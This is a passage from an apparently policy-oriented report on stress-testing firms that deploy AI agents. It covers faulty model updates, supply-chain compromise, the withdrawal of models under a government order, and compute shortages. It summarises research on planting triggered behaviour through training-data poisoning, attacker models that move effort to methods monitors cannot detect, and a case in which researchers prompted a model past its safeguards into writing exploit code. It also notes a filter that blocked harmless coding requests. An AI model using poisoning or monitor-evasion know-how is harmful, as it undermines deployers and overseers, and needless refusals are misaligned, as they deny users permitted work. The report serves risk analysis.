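A deployer can check its agents' work itself. Suppose the retailer inspects 100 refunds a day and raises an alarm if two or more are wrong. At the normal error rate of 0.2%, it will have a false alarm about once every two months. If an update raises the rate to 3%, the chance of an alarm each day is 81%. The retailer will then catch the fault after just over a day on average, having paid about 350 extra wrong refunds.

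If the update raises the error rate only to 0.5%, the limit the retailer set for itself, the chance of an alarm is 9% a day and the average wait is 11 days. By then the retailer will have paid about 330 extra wrong refunds, nearly as many as in the serious case, because the milder fault takes longer to detect.

The retailer could also have its agent process the same set of old refunds every morning and compare the results with the known answers. This test would catch many changes in the model, but it would probably have missed the bug that made Claude Code lose its reasoning. That bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and test sessions usually run without a break.

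### Deliberate compromise

An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, alter the finished model, or take over software that agents use. In each case, the deployer receives what looks like a normal update from a supplier it trusts.

An attacker can poison a model's training data, much of which comes from the public internet, so that the model misbehaves when it meets a particular cue. This may not require a large share of the data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a behaviour in models of four sizes, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish, and the largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. The study therefore shows that the number of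 documents needed may be a weak barrier, but it does not show that an attacker could make a leading model quietly approve fraudulent payments.

The finished model is a large file of numbers called weights. An intruder or a dishonest employee could alter the weights at the provider, or replace a model on a site where people download free ones. A deployer can compare a downloaded file with the developer's published fingerprint. A deployer that calls a model over the internet can't make this check and has to rely on the provider's security.

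Hijacked software packages have the strongest record of real incidents. Agents use free code libraries that many firms download automatically, so an attacker who takes over one library can reach all of those firms. In September 2025, attackers tricked a maintainer of popular JavaScript packages into giving up his login details, then published malicious versions of at least 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Developers noticed within hours. The same month, security researchers found that a tool agents use to send email had begun copying every message to an outside address, after more than a dozen harmless versions.

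In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets software call models from many providers through a single interface. These versions stole passwords and access keys, and the site that distributed the library removed them within hours. A careful deployer might well install such a library to have a backup model, so a precaution against outages can become a shared dependency.

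There is much less evidence about attacks on models themselves. Trout and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated attacks that could affect nearly all agents, including training data poisoning, but that none has caused a major loss. They add that firms rebuild much of this technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to do harm. Rebuilding helps less if the poisoned documents remain in the data for the next model.

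Insurers already distinguish between a poisoned model at one firm and a failure that affects many firms. Of the 26 insurance products and exclusions that Leung and colleagues compared, eight publicly offer cover for data poisoning, but none covers the losses that a single model provider's failure could cause across many policyholders.

### Accidents and attacks need different evidence

Nagaraj and Lee distinguish accidents from attacks by what triggers them. The timing of an accident does not depend on how deployers have arranged their systems, so a faulty update fits Nagaraj and Lee's model of a common shock unchanged, including the formula that gave a floor of 41 in the earlier example. An attacker chooses the time and target based on how the systems are arranged.

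Their Theorem 5.8 compares an attack on a shared provider with an attack on one isolated firm. The provider is the better target once its number of customers exceeds

(C + R − d + w × v) / (w × M)

Here C is the cost of attacking the provider, R the expected cost of punishment for doing so, and d the cost of attacking the isolated firm. M is the harm to each of the provider's customers, v the harm to the isolated firm, and w the value the attacker places on each unit of harm.

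Suppose C is 250, R is 150, d and v are both 10, and M and w are both 1. The threshold is then 400 customers, so provider A, with 500, is worth attacking, but provider B, with 300, is not. If A improved its security until an attack cost 500, its threshold would rise to 650 and it would no longer be worth attacking. The cloud company beneath providers A and C, with 700 dependent deployers, would still be worth attacking if an attack on it cost no more than one on A. An attacker who valued harm ten times as highly, such as a hostile state, would attack any provider with more than 74 customers even at the higher cost.

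A regulator cannot use past frequency to show that an attack is plausible or implausible. Most attackers want money and choose small, poorly defended targets, so they account for most of the recorded incidents. An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole system may not appear in the record at all. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the record is therefore misleading about the worst case, and that more years of data would not correct it. A regulator would have to rely on threat intelligence, or on a map showing how many deployers a single compromise would reach.

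Concentration can also make an attack more likely. In Corollary 5.10, an attacker puts in more effort as the prize grows, so doubling the number of agents that share a model can double the probability of an attack and, in the earlier example, nearly double the floor. For an accident, the floor doesn't depend on how many agents share the model.

Monitoring may redirect attackers instead of stopping them. In Theorem 5.18, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a method that monitors can detect and one that they cannot. If both methods are equally rewarding and returns diminish at a moderate rate (an exponent of 0.5), the attacker splits the effort evenly. If better monitoring then halves the reward from the first method, the second method's share of the effort rises from 50% to 80%. This result depends on the effort being fixed, and some attackers would give up instead. These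 theorems also assume that attackers weigh costs carefully and know how the system is arranged. Nagaraj and Lee have not fitted any of the numbers to real attackers.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

A wrong refund to a regular customer may be recoverable. A payment to a criminal abroad, or the deletion of the only copy of a file, usually is not. Theorem 2.11 in Nagaraj and Lee's paper deals with actions of this second kind. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm settles at

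h × b + h × (s − b) × g × (1 − c) × p / (1 − t)

The harm from one irreversible action is h. An agent takes such an action with probability b in normal conditions and s under the shock. The share of agents exposed to the shock is g, and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. As before, p is the probability of the shock and t is the tail level.

Suppose h is 100, b is 0.001, s is 0.2, g is 0.6, c is 0, p is 0.02 and t is 0.95. The first term, the harm that would occur anyway, is 0.1. The second is 100 × 0.199 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 4.8, so the floor is about 4.9. Halving the exposed share, g, to 0.3 lowers the floor to about 2.5. Raising prevention, c, to 0.5 has the same effect, because g and c enter the formula only through g × (1 − c). Doing both lowers the floor to about 1.3.

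A group of deployers could reduce g by using different models or by installing an update at different times. A deployer could increase c by stopping the agent from deleting backups, capping the size of its payments, or holding payments to new payees for a day so that a person can cancel them.

The formula includes neither the number of agents nor detection. Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitors act only after the irreversible action. That is reasonable for a single payment, but a faulty update can cause thousands of payments over several weeks. If the retailer catches the fault on the second day, it cannot recover what it has already paid, but it can stop the agent from making more of these payments over the next 28 days. A stress test should therefore give credit for fast detection as well as prevention, except where the first wrong action would be catastrophic.

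### Choosing the levels

The regulator should set the time at which provider A confirms the fault, so that the shock is equally severe for every deployer. A deployer that finds the fault before then and pauses its agents will do better in the test.

The other main choice is the share of A's customers that the fault reaches. A fault in the model reaches those on automatic updates, while a fault in the surrounding systems can reach all 500. No good public figure exists for the share on automatic updates, so the regulator would have to ask deployers or, better, the provider, which can see the model name in every call.

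The proposals below show how many extra wrong refunds A's customers would pay before A confirmed the fault, if every customer were like the retailer and none noticed it sooner.

| | Obvious fault | Quiet fault | Very quiet fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until A confirms it | 2 hours | 72 hours | 30 days |
| Refunds that go wrong | 25% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Extra wrong refunds with 30% of customers exposed | 31,000 | 126,000 | 135,000 |
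| With 60% exposed | 62,000 | 252,000 | 270,000 |
| With 100% exposed | 103,000 | 420,000 | 450,000 |
| Main precedent | CrowdStrike, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 and 2026 |

The times have direct precedents. CrowdStrike's 78 minutes rounds up to two hours, OpenAI took about three days to recognise its mistake, and two of the Claude faults lasted a month or more. The evidence for the error rates is much weaker, since none of these companies published the share of agents' tasks that went wrong. The rates fall from left to right because people would soon notice if a quarter of refunds were wrong, so a regulator should not combine the highest error rate with the longest delay.

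The scenario should also allow a day for the rollback, as in OpenAI's case, unless the provider withdraws the model. Providers B and C would work normally throughout, and the test would measure whether deployers realise that they need them.

A scenario for a deliberate compromise could use the same times, but the attacker would choose the date, perhaps the Friday before a holiday, and would aim for irreversible actions. The case for this scenario rests on threat intelligence and the map of shared suppliers, so a regulator should begin with an exploratory exercise.

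### Whether staged release prevents a simultaneous fault

Providers can object that they never send an update to everyone at once. If A first released a new version to 1% of its customers, only five deployers would receive it, and A would withdraw it before the other 495 were at risk. This objection is strong for obvious faults. Ranganathan and colleagues also found that 96% of serious incidents stayed within one endpoint, which suggests that containment usually works.

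Staged release is much weaker against quiet faults, because it limits the damage only if the provider detects the fault faster than it releases the update. Suppose a provider extends an update to its customers at an even rate. If it takes three days to notice a fault and wants to limit the fault to 10% of customers, the release has to last 30 days. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update to everyone in about two days. Anthropic took around three weeks to open an investigation into its first bug. With that delay, the same 10% limit would require a seven-month release, and by the end of it Anthropic would probably have a newer model to offer. A slower release also means fewer people use the new version early on, so a fault may take longer to notice.

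The early stages of a rollout are also useful only if they measure the right thing. OpenAI tried its update on a small group of users first and went ahead partly because they liked it. Anthropic also normally releases changes to small groups first, but its 2025 bugs still reached the public.

Some changes skip staged release. CrowdStrike treated its defective file as routine data, and a routine load-balancing adjustment spread Anthropic's routing bug. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised gradual releases for any change that might make its models less capable, including changes to standing instructions. Urgent security fixes will remain an exception, because releasing one over a month would leave most customers open to attack in the meantime. An attacker can also make a compromised model or package behave normally until a chosen date after it has passed every stage.

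The regulator should therefore change the scenario in response to the objection, but keep it. A quiet fault should spread over two days or more instead of reaching everyone in the same minute, and it would still be a common shock. For an obvious fault that reaches every customer within two hours, the regulator should have to name a kind of change that provider A releases to everyone at once. If A can show that it has none, the regulator should assume that the fault reaches only the customers in A's first release stage.

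## Withdrawal of a widely used model or tool

A working model or tool can become unavailable because somebody decides to end access to it. In an outage, engineers work to restore the service, and customers can expect it back within hours or days. After a withdrawal, access returns only if the decision changes, which might take two weeks or never happen, so a deployer has to choose between waiting and moving its agents to a replacement.

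The decision to withdraw a model or tool may come from a provider, a government, a court or the tool's owner. Providers retire old models and sometimes stop serving a whole class of customer. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports, for example, that Anthropic cut ties with companies more than 50% owned by a Chinese parent. A government can forbid a provider to serve certain people, and a court could order a provider to stop selling a model during a copyright dispute. A tool's owner may be a single programmer or a company as large as Microsoft.

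### The June 2026 export order

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

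Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That deadline would have fallen just before midnight in London. Customers had no warning before Anthropic's announcement, but the company may have had some. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's claim that officials first asked Anthropic to fix a flaw in Fable 5 or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.

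The flaw was a way around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Deployers could not fix the flaw or settle the argument about how serious it was.

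*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order, though customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for those services to be reconnected.

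Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and sent them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A deployer that had waited for Fable 5 would therefore have had to retest it.

The order is a severe precedent because it gave little notice and applied worldwide, and the 19-day withdrawal lasted longer than any of the provider outages described earlier. Although Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, the model was only three days old, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and most could return to the model they had used the week before.

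Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued the US government on 23 June over the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm as "existential". No court tested these claims, because Legion dropped the case once access returned.

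### A package, a reseller and a search service

In March 2016 a programmer removed 273 of his packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, after a dispute over the name of one of them. Thousands of projects used one of the removed packages, left-pad, often without their developers knowing, because other packages they used depended on it. npm recorded hundreds of failures a minute. Within ten minutes another programmer published an identical copy, but many projects kept failing because a package they relied on required version 0.0.3 and the copy was version 1.0.0. npm restored the original from a backup, and the disruption ended after two and a half hours.

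An agent that calls a model by a fixed name has the same weakness. If the provider withdraws that version, every call will fail, even if the same company offers a better model. The left-pad incident is weaker evidence that a single programmer could do this again, because npm promised to make it harder to remove code that others depend on. Its *on dependency squatter packages* (2016) shows that npm had announced a new policy by the following week. A regulator would need to check whether the owners of tools that agents use have similar rules.

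Providers can also cut off a company that resells their models. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity for three Claude models that it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says Windsurf had less than a week's notice and could not buy enough capacity from other sellers in time. Windsurf removed free users' direct access to the models, let customers connect through their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of Google's Gemini to encourage people to switch.

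Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that its rival OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). The cut-off was a common shock for Windsurf's customers, and better engineering at Windsurf would not have prevented it. Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

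Microsoft's retirement of its Bing search interfaces was more orderly. The company announced it on 12 May 2025 and closed the service 91 days later, on 11 August. Microsoft suggested a replacement that supplies web data to agents running on its own cloud, whereas the old interfaces, as Neowin's *Microsoft pulls plug on Bing Search APIs* explains, gave developers search results to use in their own software. According to PPC Land (2025), the replacement costs 40–483% more. Some customers may not have been affected, since Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that larger ones such as DuckDuckGo would keep their access.

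| Withdrawal | Who decided | Notice | When access returned | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, 2016 | Its author | None | 2.5 hours | An identical copy with a different version number |
| Claude models for Windsurf, 2025 | The provider | Less than a week | About six weeks, with a newer model | The same models from other sellers, in short supply |
| Bing search interfaces, 2025 | The tool's owner | 91 days | Never, for most users | A dearer service that works differently |
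| Fable 5, 2026 | The US government | About 90 minutes | 19 days | Anthropic's other models |

### Moving to a substitute

Suppose provider A withdraws the model behind the retailer's refund agent. The retailer must first find every place where its software calls that model. The refund agent is easy to find, but a forgotten fraud check may also call the model. Products bought from other firms may call it too, and only their suppliers can confirm this.

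The retailer then needs permission to use another model. If it stays with provider A, its existing contract may be enough. If it moves to provider B, it has to approve a new supplier, and in a regulated firm those checks can take longer than the technical work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), written at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, says a model must pass supplier onboarding, a security assessment and other checks before an institution can test it on internal data. A bank that starts these checks only after a withdrawal therefore can't test the new model on its own data until they are finished. Provider B also needs enough capacity to take on the retailer while many of A's other customers are trying to switch.

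Next, the retailer adapts its standing instructions and tools to the new model. It may ask customers for an order number that the old model would have looked up, or enter a refund in pence when the payment service expects pounds. Replaying old refunds, as in the daily check for faulty updates, would reveal such faults.

A short test will not be enough. The retailer's limit is one wrong refund in 200. If the new model handles 600 old refunds without a mistake, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below that limit. But a model as good as the old one, with an error rate of 0.2%, would pass this test only 30% of the time. A fairer test would use 3,000 refunds and allow up to eight errors. A model at the limit would be just as unlikely to pass, but the good model would pass 85% of the time. The retailer handles more than 3,000 refunds a day, so it should have enough examples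 if it kept them and knows which decisions were right.

Finally, lawyers and risk managers have to approve the change. They will want to know where B keeps customers' data and whether the retailer's contracts allow the transfer. In light of the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of the people who use their AI tools.

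For the examples below, suppose that finding the calls takes 2 days, supplier checks take 20, adapting and testing take 5, and final approval takes 3. Moving to provider B then takes 30 days, while moving to another of A's models takes 10 because it skips the supplier checks. A regulator could replace these hypothetical times by asking deployers to carry out a real move and time it.

Hudson also suggests a way to judge how close a substitute is. He combines the results of 452 public tests into scores for different kinds of banking work, on a scale where the average model scores 50 and ten points are one standard deviation. A bank could choose the best-scoring model from another provider as its fallback and set a limit on the gap it would accept. The scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a model with a good average can still be seriously weak at one task, and there are few public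 tests of compliance work, so the retailer would still have to run its 3,000 refunds.

### The same order a year later

Now suppose provider A's main model has been on sale for a year and 400 of A's 500 customers use it. The government issues the same order, and A switches the model off for everyone within 90 minutes but keeps its other models running. Of the 400 customers, 100 have a tested backup and lose one day. Another 200 can move to an older model from A in ten days. The last 100 find that the older model can't do their work, so they need 30 days to move to B or C.

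If access returns after 19 days, the total loss is 100 × 1 + 200 × 10 + 100 × 19 = 4,000 deployer-days. If the order had come three days after the model's release, perhaps 25 customers would have adopted the model, and each could have gone back to its previous one in a day. The loss would have been 25 deployer-days, so the same order does 160 times as much damage after a year of use.

If the withdrawal were permanent, the loss would rise only to 5,100 deployer-days, because every deployer would have moved by the thirtieth day. A deployer with no backup loses service in an outage until the provider recovers, but in a withdrawal only until it finds a substitute, which may be worse or cost more. The regulator therefore has more reason to find out how long a move takes than to argue about whether a withdrawal would last two months or two years.

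These figures assume that every deployer starts moving immediately, which may be unrealistic. On 12 June Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Three days later, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick resolution. Many deployers would have taken these statements as a reason to wait. If the 300 deployers without a tested backup waited a week before starting, the loss over 19 days would rise from 4,000 to 5,400 deployer-days.

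A deployer that doesn't know the end date can still limit its costs. Suppose the retailer loses £5,000 for each day without a model, and moving takes ten days and costs £30,000. Moving at once would cost £80,000 in total, the same as waiting 16 days. If the retailer waits 16 days and then moves if the model is still unavailable, it will never pay more than twice what it would have paid if it had known the end date. This rule suits a retailer but not a hospital, whose patients cannot wait 16 days. The regulator should keep the end date from participants so that the test includes this decision.

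### Whether a government could do it again

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The department had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but using one to restrict access to an AI model was new.

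Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the government to require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain it.

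Neither fits easily. The letter covered all foreign nationals, not only people connected with those countries. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also taken the view that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users of Fable 5 receive only answers and never see the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic "releases" the technology to them. Rozenshtein, however, thinks the legal basis is plausible, particularly if dangerous answers themselves count as controlled technology.

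Legion sued 11 days after the first order, and the government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the matter. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the suit ended after access returned. Even an unlawful order could stop a model for weeks, because a company that faces penalties will usually obey first and argue afterwards. A regulator therefore does not need to show that a second order would be lawful.

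Other signs suggest that a government might intervene again. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that similar actions could occur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). However, companies list many unlikely risks in such documents.

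A scenario in which a government orders the withdrawal of a model that has been in use for a year is harder to defend. Governments worry most about new abilities, and after a year other models would probably have caught up. Officials would also hesitate to stop agents that hospitals depended on. The nearest precedent for established models is the president's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, which applied to only one group of deployers. A regulator could reasonably use this scenario in an exploratory exercise, but would need better evidence before attaching penalties to the result.

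### Levels by notice and substitute

In particular, the regulator should set how much notice deployers receive and which substitutes remain on the market. The table gives the number of days that a deployer without a tested backup would lose in a permanent withdrawal if it began replacing the model or tool as soon as it heard about the withdrawal. The 120 days needed when no substitute exists include time to hire and train people to take over the agent's work.

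| Closest substitute | 90 days' notice | 5 days' notice | 90 minutes' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model from provider A (10 days to move) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| A model from provider B or C (30 days) | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| None (120 days) | 30 | 115 | 120 |

The most defensible severe level gives 90 minutes' notice on a Friday evening and leaves A's other models available, as in June. The regulator could end it after 19 days without telling participants in advance. A milder level, based on Windsurf, would give five days' notice and affect only one software company's customers, perhaps 50 deployers, who would have to move to a model from B or C.

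The bottom row applies to tools and models with unusual abilities. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the security teams that lost it had no equally capable replacement. The regulator should use this row only for services that it has confirmed have no substitute, since most refund agents could run on several models.

A regulator outside the United States should add a version of this scenario in which American deployers regain access first. American organisations regained Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still seeking permission to restore it to its international partners. Fable 5 returned everywhere at once, but a provider that learned to verify nationality could obey the next order without cutting off its American customers. British deployers would then lose the model while their American competitors kept it, and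 the US government would face less pressure to lift the order.

### Whether retirements are too routine to test

Providers routinely retire models, announce the dates in advance and usually offer a better replacement. A deployer that needs 30 days to move and has 90 days' notice can start 60 days after the announcement and still finish on time. The regulator should leave planned retirements out of the stress test and deal with any deployer that misses the date through normal supervision.

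The argument is weaker when the replacement works differently. Bing's users had three months' notice, but some had to rebuild their products around another company's search service or accept Microsoft's new terms. Notice also doesn't help a deployer that never receives it. If the retailer's customer-service product runs on a model that provider A is retiring, provider A will write to the firm that made the product, and the retailer will depend on that firm to act.

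Three of the four withdrawals described here came with less than a week's notice, so providers do not always follow their normal timetables. These cases became well known partly because they were abrupt, so they are not evidence that most withdrawals are. A provider whose contracts promised all customers 90 days' notice would have a good case for removing the five-day level from its test, but not the 90-minute level, because a government order would override the contracts.

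## Sudden rises in price or demand

A deployer may be unable to use a working model because too many others want it at the same moment or because it costs too much. Both problems come from a shortage of computing capacity. When requests exceed what a provider's computers can handle, the provider can raise its price until some customers leave, or it can ration access. If it does neither, its service may fail under the load.

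In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that when Anthropic runs short of computing power, it can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere. Delaying new customers would do the most harm in a stress test, because a deployer urgently looking for a backup provider is a new customer.

### Why capacity is slow to grow

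Anthropic buys compute capacity 12–18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's share prospectus states that "customer demand exceeds available compute".

Spending more money does not quickly end a shortage of computing power. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power and chips at $895.4 billion through 2045, but the company's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said in September 2026 that there was a huge shortage of power and labour. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes data centres that companies announced and then cancelled or built much smaller than planned.

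Providers also share some bottlenecks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its dependence on chipmaking in Taiwan as a significant vulnerability. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has also promised to cut its power use when demand on the grid peaks, so a heatwave could reduce its capacity for a few hours.

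Providers could serve more customers by diverting computing power from training, research and internal use. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on these other uses. If all its computers were interchangeable, diverting a tenth of the rest would raise the capacity for customers by 27%. Capacity is fixed over minutes, but it may not be over days. A regulator should ask each provider how quickly it could make the switch and who would decide to interrupt a training run.

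### How scarcity reaches an agent

A higher price affects an agent through its deployer's budget. Suppose the retailer spends £1,000 a day on model calls and caps its monthly spending at £45,000. If the price rises fivefold, the agent reaches the cap after nine days and stops. Customers experience an outage even though the provider is working normally. Without a cap, the agent would keep working and the monthly bill would rise from £30,000 to £150,000.

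Providers usually ration access with a rate limit, which is a maximum number of requests or amount of text per minute. They reject anything above it. A refund that takes 12 calls can hit the limit partway through and be left half-finished, as in an outage.

If the provider accepts every request, answers slow down. If every call takes a minute longer, each of the retailer's refunds takes 15 minutes instead of three, and 250 are in progress instead of 50. Each refund in progress takes up room on the provider's computers, which can make the slowdown worse.

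A deployer may respond to high bills or slow answers by switching to a weaker model. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reports that firms were turning to Chinese and open-source models to stretch their budgets. A firm that switches in a hurry will probably skip the test on 3,000 old refunds. It may then replace a visible problem with a rise in errors that nobody notices for weeks.

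### Price and quota changes

The record for 2025 and 2026 contains no sudden, large rise in the list price of a leading model. Prices fell sharply. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text had fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Costs rose mainly when providers changed their terms, and they also rose for anyone who rented chips.

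| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| From 2025 | Anthropic runs short of capacity as its coding agent grows, limits free use and raises some prices |
| April 2026 | Anthropic removes heavy users of other companies' agents from its flat-rate plans |
| July 2026 | OpenAI cuts prices fivefold |
| September 2026 | Anthropic cuts the price of its Opus models by 20% |
| Year to October 2026 | The rent for Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract rises 60% |
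| October 2026 | Reports say Anthropic ends large customers' discounts once they reach their contract limits |

The April change shows how a deployer's costs can jump while list prices stay the same. Morales reports that the usage allowed by a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost up to $14,000 at OpenAI's per-call prices, or 70 times the subscription price. A small firm running agents on a flat-rate plan could face a similar increase if the provider ended the plan, but only if it had been using the full allowance.

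Large customers face a milder version of this problem. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a business that reaches the usage limit in its Anthropic contract has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more. It is likely to reach the limit in a busy period, when an interruption would do the most harm. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, attributes the tiers that OpenAI introduced in September to the same shortage.

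The 60% rise in chip rents matters most to deployers that rent chips to run their own models. It would affect the price of a call to Claude much less. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion, so it could recover a 60% rise in that cost by raising prices about 9%. A provider might still charge far more in a shortage, because customers would bid for limited capacity.

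### Overloads that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is an overload that continues even after demand falls, because the overload itself creates extra work. Bronson and colleagues describe the idea in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021).

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients give up on a request after five seconds and retry up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returns to 5. If the server's queue can hold 150 requests, the server does not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation.

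The server did not recover because a full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so it was processing requests that clients had given up on ten seconds earlier. Those clients had sent the requests again, and six attempts at each would turn 5 requests a second into 30. When Isaacs and colleagues shortened the queue to 35, the server recovered. A queue of that length clears in 3.5 seconds, before any client gives up, and the server immediately rejects any requests beyond that.

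Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, including four each at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 35% involved a surge in load, and about 45% involved engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and in over half the cases engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by rejecting requests. Companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents, so typical overloads are probably shorter.

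Retries do the most harm when they arrive together. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 agents encountered a brief fault at a model provider and all retried at the same fixed interval. Every wave of retries hit the provider's rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. A random delay before each retry would have spread the retries out.

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, November 2026) reports experiments that reproduced metastable failure on the software that runs language models. The experiments kept three open models at 60% of capacity, raised the load to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then returned it to 60%. Clients timed out after two minutes and made up to four attempts per request. Every model recovered within 12 minutes when clients didn't retry, but none recovered when they did, because four attempts per request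 turned a load of 60% into 240%.

Smaller surges did less damage. All three models recovered from a surge to 1.5 times capacity despite the retries, and two recovered from a surge to twice capacity. According to Zhang and Wang, a surge becomes dangerous when clearing the backlog would take about as long as clients will wait.

They also tested several remedies. Telling the model's software to drop abandoned requests did not restore service while clients kept retrying. Limiting retries to 10% of first attempts restored service, but on the model they studied most closely it left nearly half the requests from the surge unanswered. Attaching each retry to the work already under way for the same request got all of those requests answered, but a third to half of the answers were late.

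Agents can cause a second kind of metastable failure, even without retries. An agent resends the whole conversation with every call, and the provider saves work by keeping earlier parts in memory. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a surge can fill this memory. The system then has to process whole conversations again, so tasks take longer, more of them overlap, and they need still more memory. Doubling the arrival rate of new tasks for ten minutes cut useful output over the next hour by 88%, but raising it by a third did no lasting harm. Before the surge, the usual warning signs, such as queue length, showed plenty of spare capacity.

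In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran 12 pairs of tests that differed only in a five-minute burst of extra tasks. In nine pairs, only the system that received the burst stayed degraded. In two pairs both systems degraded, and in one neither did. Limiting new tasks restored only one of seven collapsed systems, whereas suspending tasks already under way restored all seven within minutes. However, suspending tasks would stop the retailer's agents partway through their work, perhaps after they had paid a refund but before they had recorded it.

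These experiments used a handful of chips and open models. They show how a surge can cause an outage, but they can't predict how large a surge would bring down OpenAI's or Google's services, because a large provider can spread the load over thousands of machines and has engineers monitoring them.

### Outages that demand helped to cause

OpenAI has had at least one large failure of this type. On 8 November 2023, many requests to all its models failed between 5:42 and 7:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI's account doesn't give the year, but IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023) records an incident at exactly those times, and Engadget's *ChatGPT was down for more than 90 minutes* (2023) reported it that day. A configuration change caused a separate outage on the same date in 2024, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT currently unavailable* (2024).

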